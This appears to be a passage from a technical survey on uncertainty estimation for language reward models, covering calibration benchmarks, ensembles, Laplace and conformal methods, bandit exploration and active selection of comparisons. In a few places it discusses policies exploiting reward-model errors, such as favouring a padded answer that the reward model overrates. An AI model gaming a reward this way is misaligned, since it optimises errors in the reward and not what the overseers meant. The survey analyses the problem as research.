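| Method | OpenBookQA, 8B | MMLU, 4B | MMLU, 8B | MMLU, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
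| Plain adapter | 0.056 | 0.257 | 0.218 | 0.208 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.033 | 0.116 | 0.126 | 0.109 |
| Dropout | 0.060 | 0.251 | 0.219 | 0.202 |
| Ensemble | 0.057 | 0.232 | 0.192 | 0.128 |
| Laplace | 0.071 | 0.120 | 0.114 | 0.144 |
| BLoB | 0.033 | 0.148 | 0.149 | 0.171 |
| ScalaBL | 0.026 | 0.116 | 0.141 | 0.128 |
| TFB | 0.041 | 0.187 | 0.168 | 0.152 |

The 2019 ranking did not hold. Dropout was no better than a plain adapter at 8 billion parameters. Ensembles ranked sixth of the nine methods at that size, although they tied for second at 14 billion. Temperature scaling, which had done poorly in 2019, ranked first or second at all five model sizes. The ensembles probably declined partly because their ten adapters share a frozen network, whereas the members of the 2019 ensembles shared only their training data.

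At 8 billion parameters, Laplace was the worst method on the familiar questions and the best on the shifted ones. Its results at 14 billion suggest that underconfidence explains this. It answered 94.7% of OpenBookQA questions correctly but had an ECE of 0.152. Only 5.3% of its answers were wrong, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.053 of that ECE, and the rest is underconfidence. Its ECE on MMLU was about the same, at 0.144. A model that is underconfident on easy questions looks better calibrated when the questions get harder, whether or not its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

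*Bayesian-LoRA* reports nearly the opposite result for Laplace. After training on the same OpenBookQA questions, Laplace had the best ECE on familiar data and under small shifts, but the paper's own method, which learns its uncertainty during training, beat it on three of four distant MMLU domains. The Laplace results evidently depend on the base model and settings, so I would not assume that either ranking holds generally.

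Samplawski and colleagues consider MMLU a poor test of dataset shift, because the answers depend mostly on what the base model learned in pretraining. They prefer a task in which the model works out the output of a logic circuit. The model is trained on circuits written as formulas and tested on circuits drawn as diagrams, or the reverse. The 4-billion-parameter models trained on formulas did badly on diagrams. Several methods scored exactly 61.3% with every random seed, which suggests that they gave the same answer to almost every question.

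Temperature scaling barely changed the ECE on formulas, from 0.025 to 0.024, but raised it on diagrams from 0.266 to 0.293. It also raised the average negative log-likelihood on diagrams from 0.773 to 0.848, while always predicting 50% would score 0.693. This is probably because the fitted temperature was below 1, which made a slightly underconfident model more confident before its accuracy fell sharply on diagrams. TFB had the highest ECE on formulas, at 0.086, but the lowest on diagrams, at 0.064. When the shift was from diagrams to formulas, temperature scaling did best at 8 billion parameters.

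A third test added pixel noise to radiology images. At the highest noise level, plain adapters still assigned high confidence to their wrong answers, while Laplace, BLoB, ScalaBL and TFB assigned much lower confidence to theirs. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

The number of labels mattered as much as the method. On Winogrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank sentences, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 160 examples had an ECE of 0.264 with a plain adapter, 0.252 with an ensemble and 0.126 with BLoB. With 10,234 examples, every method had an ECE between 0.023 and 0.058. Temperature scaling reached 0.132 in the small-data case, but it used a validation set of 30,164 labelled examples, which someone with only 160 human judgements of reward would not have.

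Computational overhead has also changed the comparison. Daxberger and colleagues found that last-layer Laplace added almost none, but in the 2026 tests, Laplace over all the adapters used far more memory than any other method.

No method has replaced ensembles as the best overall. Ray and Srivastava (2026), in *VOLTA*, also find no consensus on the best method across kinds of data and shift, though they promote their own.

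### Fixed shifts and searching policies

In all these benchmarks, the researchers chose the shift in advance and tested every method on the same blurred photographs or physics questions. In reward learning, a policy's outputs depend on the reward model it trains against, so policies trained against two reward models with equal ECE on a fixed test can produce quite different responses.

Optimising a policy favours inputs that the reward model wrongly scores highly, whereas adding pixel noise to images does not. The two shifts therefore differ in more than strength, and heavy noise may even take an image further from the training data than a KL penalty lets a policy go.

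Confident errors were common even without a search for them. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on ten classes of bacterial DNA, then tested them on a mix that included sequences from 60 classes the models had never seen. Even the best method, an ensemble, was right on fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence.

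## Offline tests of language reward models: calibration and detection of errors

An offline test scores a fixed set of responses and involves no policy. It can measure whether a reward model's predicted probabilities match people's choices, and whether its uncertainty estimate is high where the model is wrong. In an early test, an ensemble of language reward models was well calibrated but poor at detecting errors.

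### Calibrated predictions and weak disagreement

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, started every ensemble member from the same pretrained language model of 417 million parameters. They replaced its final layer with a randomly initialized one that outputs a reward, then trained the whole network on people's choices between two summaries of a Reddit post. For each member, they either counted a comparison double or dropped it, with equal probability, so each member learned from a different random subset of about half the 92,858 training comparisons. They used 2,284 comparisons of news summaries to test the models on data unlike the training set.

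The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated on both Reddit and news summaries, and calibration improved with more data and larger models. However, the news summaries were a mild test of calibration, because the models were about as accurate on them as on the Reddit summaries, and overconfidence is less likely when accuracy doesn't fall. The 417-million-parameter models agreed with the human labellers on 61.8% of Reddit comparisons and 61.4% of news comparisons, and the 1.3-billion-parameter models on 64.8% and 65.9%.

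Gleave and Irving then used the ensemble to decide which comparisons were worth labelling. At each step they drew 16 unlabelled comparisons at random and revealed the human label for one of them, up to 4,096 labels. They tried three selection rules:

- take the comparison whose predicted probability is closest to 50%;
- pick an ensemble member at random and take the comparison for which it predicts the highest reward (Thompson sampling);
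- take the comparison on which the members' probabilities vary most.

None did significantly better than choosing at random. The first rule may have failed because it favours pairs with high aleatoric uncertainty. The variance rule should avoid this problem, and a similar rule had helped in many simulated robotics and Atari tasks. (The test may also understate what selection can do, since the rules could only choose among existing pairs of summaries and could not request more informative ones.)

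There were three possible explanations: the uncertainty estimates were poor, the selection rules used them badly, or all the comparisons were about equally informative. Human labels can't easily separate these, because one person's choice doesn't show whether the correct probability was 0.6 or 0.9. Gleave and Irving therefore trained a reward model on the full dataset and used it as an oracle in place of the human labellers. They trained new ensembles on a subset of the comparisons, with labels drawn at random from the oracle's probabilities. Because they knew the correct probability for every comparison, they could measure an ensemble's error as the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's.

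The rank correlation between this error and the members' variance was 0.25 with three members and reached at most 0.36, with 42 members. If error and variance follow a joint normal distribution once converted to ranks, the higher-variance comparison in a random pair would also have the larger error about 58% of the time at a correlation of 0.25 and 62% at 0.36, compared with 50% by guessing. The five-member ensembles common in later policy experiments probably fall towards the lower end of this range.

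Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. The oracle test shows that disagreement was a poor guide to error, which largely explains why label selection failed, but it doesn't show why disagreement was a poor guide. Finding out would require an ensemble of separately pretrained language models, which they recommend but didn't train. Their coin-flip test is consistent with their suspicion. Giving members different halves of the data made no significant difference to the correlation, so differences in the comparisons didn't produce much useful disagreement.

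They also suggest, by extrapolation, that thousands of members might be enough, which seems optimistic. For Gaussian scores, the relative error of a variance estimate is 100% with three members and 22% with 42. If the correlation rose mainly because the variance estimate became less noisy, most of that improvement had already happened by 42 members. Adding more copies of the same pretrained model would also not remove an error they all share.

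### Four methods under one procedure

Most later work picked one uncertainty method and went straight to policy training. *RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, instead compared four methods on the same data:

| Method | What varies | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model | 32B |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 low-rank adapters, each with its own linear head | 4B |
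| Monte Carlo dropout | 20 dropout masks before the output layer | 4B |
| Bayesian linear head | Last-layer Laplace approximation on a frozen language model | 32B |

The dropout version also differs from the others in using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Its implicit reward is, up to a constant for each prompt, a multiple of $\log[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$, which measures how much more likely the response is under the trained model than under the original. A difference in results between dropout and the other methods could therefore come from DPO.

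The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and the Tulu 3 mixture (273,000). Some reward models started from general Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Others started from Skywork versions of Qwen3 with up to 8 billion parameters, which had already been trained on about 26 million preference pairs. All the models were tested on RewardBench, which covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

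#### How the metrics work

Each method gives a reward $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, which define an interval from $r-\beta u$ to $r+\beta u$. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses don't overlap. Let $w$ be the share of correct predictions, $CT$ the share of all comparisons that the model gets right confidently ("confident true"), and $CF$ the share that it gets wrong confidently ("confident false"). The ranking score is

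$$RS_\alpha=\frac{CT}{w+\alpha(1-w)}-\frac{CF}{(1-w)+\alpha w}.$$

At $\alpha=0$, the score is the share of correct predictions that are confident minus the share of errors that are confident, so it does not account for accuracy. At $\alpha=1$, it is $CT-CF$. *RewardUQ* uses $\alpha=0.2$ as a compromise.

Suppose that a model gets 80% of comparisons right. It is confident and right on 50% of all comparisons, and confident and wrong on 4%. At $\alpha=0.2$, its score is $0.50/0.84-0.04/0.36=0.48$. If it reported no uncertainty, every prediction would count as confident and the score would fall to 0.40, so the uncertainty estimate adds 0.08. But a model that is 90% accurate and reports no uncertainty scores 0.62. At this $\alpha$, ten points of accuracy can outweigh a fairly good uncertainty estimate, so a high ranking score is not enough to show that a method finds its own errors. At $\alpha=0$,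 the first model would score 0.43 and both models without uncertainty would score zero.

The score also depends on $\beta$, which was 2 for heads and dropout and 0.5 for the Bayesian head. A smaller $\beta$ narrows the intervals, so more predictions count as confident, both correct and incorrect. Some of the differences between methods may therefore reflect this choice of $\beta$. Constant offsets between ensemble members can also make the intervals overlap even when every member scores the same response higher.

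*RewardUQ* measures calibration with ordinary ECE and with a version for bounds. The bound version converts the intervals into a lower and an upper bound on the preference probability, and counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside those bounds. Wide bounds therefore score well, and a model whose bounds were always 0% and 100% would have no bound error.

#### What the comparison found

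The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on UltraFeedback. Tuning may have contributed to that exception, since all the hyperparameters were chosen on UltraFeedback. The search covered 27 combinations for the ensemble and only nine for the Bayesian head.

The starting model mattered more than the method, and so did its size, up to a point. The heads and the Bayesian head both depend on embeddings from a frozen network. They did worse than adapters and dropout, which can change what the network represents, when that network was a general Qwen3 model, but they improved a great deal when it was a Skywork reward model. Starting from Skywork raised accuracy as well as the share of confident correct predictions, so the ranking score alone can't show how much the uncertainty estimates improved. Still, most earlier studies had started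 from general language models, and a better starting model would probably have helped them more than a different uncertainty method.

This complicates the Bayesian interpretation, because the posterior of the linear head is computed only from the new comparisons. It treats the embeddings as fixed and does not account for the 26 million pairs that shaped them.

The methods differed little in calibration. ECE was typically below 0.10 and the bound error below 0.04. The clearest failure was the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, where the bound error rose sharply, perhaps because of overfitting. Most of the small models' probabilities were near 50%, and the rest were slightly overconfident. Ranking scores improved less and less as models grew, which the paper attributes to larger models being more overconfident.

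The paper omits reinforcement learning on the grounds that the many settings of policy training would obscure the quality of the uncertainty estimates. This is a reasonable way to compare the estimates, but it doesn't show whether the ranking would hold for policies. The ranking score weights every confident error on RewardBench equally, while a policy may exploit a few of them repeatedly.

### Error on the less uncertain half

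*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (June 2026) measures error on the less uncertain half of the test cases for many methods, including its own, UARM. The reward models predict numerical ratings: helpfulness in HelpSteer, the overall score in UltraFeedback and the severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF.

The list includes several kinds of conformal prediction, which turns a model's past errors into intervals with guaranteed coverage. In the basic version, one sets aside some labelled data, measures the model's errors on it, and finds a margin large enough to cover 90% of them. The prediction plus or minus this margin then covers at least 90% of new ratings on average, if the new cases come from the same distribution. This interval is equally wide for every response, so it can't rank responses by uncertainty. Quantile regression predicts percentiles of the rating, such as the 5th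 and 95th, so its intervals vary in width between responses.

UARM predicts quantiles at evenly spaced levels and takes the shortest run of neighbouring gaps between them as its interval. A fifth of the training set is held out to determine how many gaps the run needs to reach 90% coverage. The width of the interval is the uncertainty estimate.

The table gives $R^2$ (the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions explain) and mean squared error (MSE) on the retained half.

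| Method | HelpSteer: R² | MSE | UltraFeedback: R² | MSE | PKU-SafeRLHF: R² | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random half | 0.357 | 0.611 | 0.563 | 1.481 | 0.850 | 0.173 |
| Dropout | 0.369 | 0.437 | 0.607 | 0.949 | 0.863 | 0.073 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.433 | 0.632 | 0.473 | 0.881 | 0.110 |
| Split conformal | 0.378 | 0.544 | 0.609 | 1.345 | 0.866 | 0.159 |
| Conformal quantile regression | 0.409 | 0.432 | 0.623 | 0.406 | 0.881 | 0.147 |
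| UARM | 0.543 | 0.387 | 0.794 | 0.383 | 0.985 | 0.013 |

UARM does best throughout. Whether ensembles or dropout do better depends on the dataset and the metric. Ensembles have a higher $R^2$ than dropout on all three datasets. Their squared error is about the same as dropout's on HelpSteer, much lower on UltraFeedback and higher on PKU-SafeRLHF. Dropout has a slightly lower mean absolute error on HelpSteer (0.506 against 0.509) and a clearly lower one on PKU-SafeRLHF.

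A method can have both lower squared error and lower $R^2$ than another because each method keeps a different half of the data, and the variance of the ratings differs between halves. $R^2$ is one minus the squared error divided by this variance, so the variance can be calculated from the table. On UltraFeedback, it was about 3.4 in a random half, 2.4 in the half that dropout kept and 1.3 in the half that the ensemble kept. On PKU-SafeRLHF, it was about 1.2 in a random half, 0.5 for dropout and 0.9 for the ensemble. On both datasets, the method that kept the more uniform ratings had the lower squared error.

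Much of the apparent skill at finding errors therefore comes from selecting cases where the ratings vary little. On the UltraFeedback responses that the ensemble kept, squared error was 68% lower, but the ratings also varied 62% less, so $R^2$ rose only from 0.563 to 0.632. Training a policy to score highly pushes it toward responses with unusually high scores, so it gains little from a reward model that is reliable mostly on responses of similar quality.

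The coverage guarantee applies only on average over data like the calibration set, and a policy's responses drift away from that set as training proceeds. Even without this shift, 90% coverage leaves one response in ten outside its interval, and choosing the highest-scoring response out of many may well select one of these. The interval must also cover noise in the ratings, so its width combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

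The abstract of *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* promises less exploitation of reward errors and better final policies. Its experiments contain only the offline comparison, and its limitations section leaves evaluation in reinforcement learning largely to future work. What it does offer is a proposed rule for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the policy writes several responses to a prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The proposal multiplies each response's influence by

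$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+n_i^2},$$

where $s^2$ is the estimated variance of the true rewards within the group and $n_i^2$ is the noise variance implied by the width of response $i$'s interval. A response with $n_i=s$ has half its usual influence, and one with a very wide interval has almost none.

An example in the paper shows why this might help and where it falls short. A padded answer gets a reward of 20 and a good, brief answer gets 8. The group average is 9, so ordinary GRPO encourages the padded answer and slightly discourages the good one. If the padded answer has a wide interval, the new rule stops encouraging it. But the rule still discourages the good answer, because it compares every reward with the unweighted average of 9.

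### Calibration on shifted text

A policy changes the responses while the prompts stay much the same. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) calls this response shift and distinguishes it from prompt shift, where the prompts contain new kinds of question. The two shifts affect calibration quite differently.

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a single reward model from the OpenAssistant project on comparisons of summaries. They translated the prompts, the summaries or both from English into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

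| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 0.145 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.108 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.200 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.198 |

Translating the prompts barely reduced accuracy and slightly improved calibration, but translating the responses made both clearly worse. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives 86.8% for English responses and 85.7% for translated ones. On that assumption, confidence fell by about one point while accuracy fell by 6.6 points.

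To vary the shift more finely, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random with increasing probability. When responses were lightly damaged, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so calibration got worse. When they were heavily damaged, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. This improvement means little, because the original human preference may no longer apply when both responses are nearly random words. A model that gives probabilities close to 50% is then well calibrated but useless.

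Calibration was worst at moderate shifts, so ECE can't measure how far a policy has moved from the training data, since a value of 0.1 could come from familiar text or from gibberish. Moderate shifts may be the more relevant ones for a policy under a KL penalty, although random word changes are not much like the changes an optimiser makes.

Could one at least detect the shifted responses? LeVine and colleagues tried the energy score, a standard tool for classifiers, which for two responses with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ is

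$$S=-\log(e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}).$$

A higher energy score is supposed to mean less familiar text. The AUROC for telling translated from original text was 0.73 for translated responses, 0.63 for translated prompts and 0.77 when both were translated. The score works moderately well on this test, but it would be a bad guard against a policy that exploits reward errors. It falls whenever either reward rises, so a response that the model wrongly rates very highly looks especially familiar. With rewards of 1 and 0, the score is −1.3. If a meaningless response with a reward of 7 replaces the first one, the score drops to −7. The score also depends on the overall level of the rewards, which Bradley–Terry training leaves undetermined.

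#### Differences between prompts and benchmarks

Miscalibration can vary between prompts even on familiar data. *InfAlign* (2024) used a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons to score 100 responses to each of ten prompts. In this paper, calibration means that a response's score matches its rank among the starting policy's responses to the same prompt, which is a different property from low ECE. On most prompts the scores clearly differed from the ranks, and the size of the difference depended on the prompt. A single correction for all prompts, such as one temperature, couldn't remove this variation.

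Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of the Bradley–Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones. They converted each prompt's four rewards into probabilities that each response was the best, and computed ECE over all these probabilities. Better calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest for accuracy on safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that small slips in the last two can make an answer completely wrong, so confidence matches correctness less closely.

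Some of this correlation is automatic. If a model always gives 100% to one response and 0% to the other three, its ECE with this way of pooling the predictions is exactly half its error rate, so any gain in accuracy also lowers its ECE. For very confident models, ECE on this benchmark may therefore add little information beyond accuracy. Thies and colleagues leave the effect of calibration on policy training to future work.

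These tests exclude the part of RewardBench 2 where several responses are equally good, and many reward models do poorly on such prompts. For a prompt asking for a winner at Wimbledon 2019, one popular reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used the spread of scores under dropout to group responses with similar scores. This reduced such false distinctions but made the models somewhat worse at telling good responses from bad.

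### A decision that needs calibrated scores

Best-of-$n$ sampling with a fixed $n$ uses only the order of the scores, but a good choice of $n$ depends on their actual values. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, studied this choice with process reward models, which score the steps of a solution as a language model writes it. One can read each score as the probability that the language model will reach the right answer from that step.

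If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the number of attempts needed to have at least one success with probability $C$ is

$$N=\frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)},$$

rounded up. For $C=95\%$, a question with $p=0.5$ needs five attempts and one with $p=0.1$ needs 29. If the reward model reports 0.5 when the truth is 0.1, the system stops after five attempts and has only a 41% chance of having found a right answer. Overestimates are therefore costly here, whether or not the model ranks the attempts correctly.

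Park and colleagues also found that process reward models overestimated the probability of a correct answer, particularly for weaker language models and for problems from the AIME competition, which were harder than the reward models' training problems. The true probability depends on which language model continues the solution, and that information is not part of a process reward model's input. Temperature scaling was inadequate, so Park and colleagues continued each partial solution many times, counted how often the answer was correct, and retrained the last layer to predict quantiles of the success rate. With this correction, choosing the number of attempts separately for each question reduced computation while keeping accuracy about the same. Using a low quantile instead of the average protects against making too few attempts.

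*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) replaced the quantile regression with a method based on optimal transport, which ensures that a higher quantile never falls below a lower one. This improved calibration further for reward models whose rankings were already reliable, and best-of-$n$ with an adaptive $n$ generally did better with the calibrated scores than with uncalibrated ones. Quantile regression and the optimal transport method both use the reward model's internal representation of the solution, so unlike temperature scaling, they can change the order of the scores as well as their level.

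## Bandit and label-selection experiments

In most of the tests described so far, the training data did not depend on the uncertainty estimates. When a system chooses actions using a reward model that is still being trained, the estimates help determine which data it collects next. If the reward model wrongly rates an action as poor with high confidence, the system never tries that action or gets the data that would correct the error.

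### Thompson sampling in a contextual bandit

The contextual bandit is the simplest problem with this feedback loop. At each step $t$ a context $X_t$ arrives and an algorithm chooses one of $k$ actions. It observes the reward for that action, but not what the others would have paid. The choice has no effect on later contexts, so the algorithm doesn't need to plan ahead. For a language model, the context would be a prompt and the actions would be candidate responses. The usual measure of success is cumulative regret,

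$$R=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t (r_t^*-r_t)\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward the algorithm receives and $r_t^*$ is the reward for the best action in that context.

An algorithm that always takes the action with the highest predicted reward can settle on a mediocre one. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, uses the posterior to avoid this:

1. Draw one reward function at random from the current posterior.
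2. Compute each action's reward under that function, given the context.
3. Take the action with the highest reward.
4. Observe the actual reward and update the posterior.

With an ensemble, step 1 means picking a member at random. With dropout, it means picking a random mask.

Suppose that action A has a posterior mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while B has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two posteriors are independent and normal, B gets the higher draw about 35% of the time, so the algorithm tries it often. If further trials leave B's mean at 0.8 but cut its standard deviation to 0.1, B gets the higher draw only about 8% of the time. The algorithm therefore explores less as evidence accumulates, provided that the standard deviations are about right.

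### Approximate posteriors in bandits

In *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown*, Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek (2018) tested how Thompson sampling performs when the posterior is only approximate. They ran it with a Gaussian process, variational inference, dropout and a bootstrap ensemble of ten networks. Two other methods used Bayesian linear regression, which has an exact posterior. One applies the regression directly to the context. The other, neural-linear, trains a network and applies the regression to its last hidden layer. For numerical rewards with Gaussian noise of known size, this gives the same posterior as a last-layer Laplace approximation, so neural-linear closely resembles the Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ*. The baselines were a greedy network, which always takes the action it scores highest, and an ε-greedy one, which sometimes takes a random action instead.

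Riquelme and colleagues built bandits from eight public datasets, on subjects such as mushrooms, forest cover and jokes. Some of these require hardly any exploration, so they also designed the wheel problem, in which the context is a random point in a disc of radius 1. One safe action has a mean reward of 1.2 everywhere in the disc. The other four have a mean reward of 1.0, except that when the point lies further than $\delta$ from the centre, one of them, determined by the quadrant, has a mean reward of 50. At $\delta=0.95$, only about 10% of contexts offer the large reward, and an algorithm finds it only by trying the right one of four actions that usually give slightly less reward than the safe one.

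The table gives regret as a percentage of the regret from choosing at random, for the versions with hand-picked settings.

| Method | Statlog | Covertype | Financial | Wheel, δ = 0.5 | Wheel, δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.3 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 10.7 |
| Neural-linear | 0.9 | 29.9 | 11.4 | 1.1 | 11.4 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.7 | 26.2 | 9.2 | 5.9 | 102.6 |
| Dropout | 2.4 | 30.7 | 17.6 | 43.8 | 108.2 |
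| Gaussian process | 3.9 | 46.3 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 65.3 |
| Variational | 12.6 | 58.2 | 22.6 | 8.4 | 102.4 |
| Greedy network | 2.9 | 27.7 | 12.7 | 25.1 | 104.7 |
| ε-greedy network | 2.1 | 27.4 | 12.4 | 5.2 | 85.4 |

On the real datasets the greedy network is hard to beat. Riquelme and colleagues think the randomness of its training often provided enough exploration, so these columns are weak evidence about uncertainty estimates. The wheel is a stricter test. An algorithm that always took the safe action would score about 120 at $\delta=0.95$, so the methods with scores above 100 mostly kept taking that action. At $\delta=0.99$ the same strategy would score about 104, as dropout and the greedy network did.

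The ensemble probably failed because its members made similar predictions. All ten networks had been trained on rewards of about 1.0 for the four risky actions, and almost none on a reward of 50, so picking a member at random rarely changed the action. The linear methods adapt faster because a single extreme reward immediately changes an exact posterior, but they do not perform well reliably. When Riquelme and colleagues used settings tuned on Statlog, linear regression's score on the wheel at $\delta=0.95$ worsened from 11 to 81, and neural-linear scored 36.

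The Gaussian process did best in the table on Financial but poorly on Covertype. Riquelme and colleagues stopped adding data to it after 1,000 observations to limit its computation. It still took 18 to 82 times as long to run as the greedy network, compared with about 1.4 to 2.4 times for neural-linear.

#### Why variational inference did badly

Critics of variational inference usually say that it underestimates uncertainty, which would lead to too little exploration. Riquelme and colleagues tested this with a linear model, for which they could compute both the exact posterior and the best approximation with independent weights.

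Suppose two weights each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Variational inference with independent weights gives each a variance of 0.19, the variance that remains once the other weight is known. A wider approximation keeps both variances at 1 but drops the correlation, so it often draws combinations of weights that the data have ruled out. The narrow approximation explored nearly as well as the exact posterior, and in one simulation it did better. Its mean rank among about 50 algorithm versions was 14.3, compared with 13.9 for the exact posterior and 33.1 for the wide approximation.

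Underestimated uncertainty therefore can't be the main problem in the linear case. Ordinary variational training did much worse than the narrow approximation it was supposed to find, and it improved slowly with more training steps. Supervised training can continue until the uncertainty estimates settle, but a bandit algorithm has to act after every observation. Riquelme and colleagues usually trained for only 20 or 100 small batches between updates, so the algorithm used half-trained estimates to choose which data to collect next. The linear and neural-linear methods avoid this problem because they compute the posterior over their linear weights by formula.

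The feedback loop also makes a posterior hard to check afterwards. If an algorithm gets stuck on one action, it collects plenty of data on that action and none on the others. Its approximate posterior may then closely match the exact posterior for those data, even though the algorithm's regret is very high.

### Joint predictions

Testing predictions one at a time can miss how much one outcome reveals about later ones, which matters for exploration. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen et al., 2021) illustrates this with two coins. One is known to be fair. The other lands either always heads or always tails, with equal probability. Each coin has a 50% chance of heads on the next flip, but the best way to get many heads is to flip the second coin first, because one flip shows which kind it is. Over ten flips, keeping that coin after heads and switching to the fair one after tails gives 7.25 heads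 on average, compared with 5 from flipping only the fair coin.

The same thing can happen with a reward model and two responses, A and B. Suppose that each of two ensembles has two equally plausible members, which give the probability that each response is good:

| What the members disagree about | Member 1 (A, B) | Member 2 (A, B) | P(A good) | P(B good) | P(both good) | P(B good), once A proves good |
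|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Which response is better | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The two ensembles make the same prediction for each response, with the same variance of 0.16 between members, so neither ECE nor any uncertainty estimate computed for one response at a time can distinguish them. Asking a person to compare A with B would largely settle which member of the second ensemble is right, but it would be useless for the first, whose members both give A and B equal scores.

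Osband and colleagues measured this difference on classification problems with two-dimensional inputs, where randomly generated networks produced the labels. They computed the KL divergence between the true probabilities and each method's predictions for one label at a time (marginal loss) and for ten labels at once (joint loss).

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Marginal loss | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
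| Single network | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.793 | 0.080 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Variational | 0.792 | 0.079 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.793 | 0.081 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.790 | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.796 | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

After tuning, the methods were almost equally good at single predictions, but their joint losses differed by up to 45%. The three methods with the lowest joint loss had the three highest ECEs, although the ECEs were close together. Ensembles, dropout and variational inference performed almost no better than a single network.

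Osband and colleagues add a fixed random network, called a prior function, to each ensemble member. Near the training data, the trained part of each member learns to cancel out the prior function. Farther away it doesn't, so the members keep disagreeing. An ordinary ensemble doesn't guarantee this disagreement, as the wheel problem showed. A hypermodel produces similar variety by using one network to generate the weights of many others. Langevin sampling, which adds noise to training steps so that the weights move through the posterior, needed far more computation than the other methods.

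Osband and colleagues then used the methods for Thompson sampling in bandits with 1,000 actions and 50,000 steps, leaving out Langevin sampling because it required too much computation. Regret correlated strongly with joint loss but not significantly with marginal loss. The remaining methods had nearly identical marginal losses, though, so marginal loss could hardly have explained differences in regret. The experiment shows that methods with equally good single predictions can make very different decisions, but it doesn't show that the quality of single predictions is unimportant. The bandits' rewards also came from the same kind of random network as the data in the prediction test.

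Theory gives some reason to expect a similar result elsewhere. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) proves that a broad class of decision problems, including bandits, requires accurate joint predictions. Getting them may take only modest computation. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) attaches a small extra network to an ordinary one and reports better joint predictions than an ensemble with prior functions, with less computation. The original comparison did not include a Laplace approximation, although a linearised one is a Gaussian process and so provides joint predictions automatically. *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization* (2023) notes this omission.

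### Choosing comparisons for language reward models

Gleave and Irving's selection rules could choose only among existing pairs of summaries, and they did no better than random choice. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) instead had Google's small Gemini Nano model write 100 new responses to each prompt, and the algorithm selected two for comparison. An ensemble of ten small heads on the frozen language model provided the uncertainty estimates. The human raters were replaced by a reward model based on the much larger Gemini Pro, which agreed with people on 75.5% of held-out helpfulness comparisons.

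Dwaracherla and colleagues compared four selection rules:

- passive selection takes two responses at random;
- Boltzmann selection favours responses with high predicted reward and uses no uncertainty estimate;
- infomax takes the pair on which the ensemble disagrees most, like Gleave and Irving's variance rule;
- double Thompson sampling draws two ensemble members and takes the favourite response of each.

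Double Thompson sampling needed only about a tenth as many comparisons to match the performance of passive selection with 30,000. It also clearly beat Boltzmann selection, so concentrating on high-scoring responses doesn't explain the whole gain. Infomax did well early but later fell far behind, possibly because it spent comparisons resolving uncertainty about responses already known to be poor.

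The final policy used the learned reward model to select the best of 100 responses from Gemini Nano. The simulated rater preferred the selected responses to Gemini Nano's ordinary ones more often when double Thompson sampling had chosen the comparisons. Best-of-100 sampling corresponds to a KL divergence of about 3.6 nats by the usual formula, and the language model itself was not trained, so the experiment doesn't show whether these reward models would withstand stronger optimisation. The prediction results resemble those of the Neural Testbed. After 40,000 comparisons, the ensemble had about the same marginal loss as a single reward model but a much lower joint loss.

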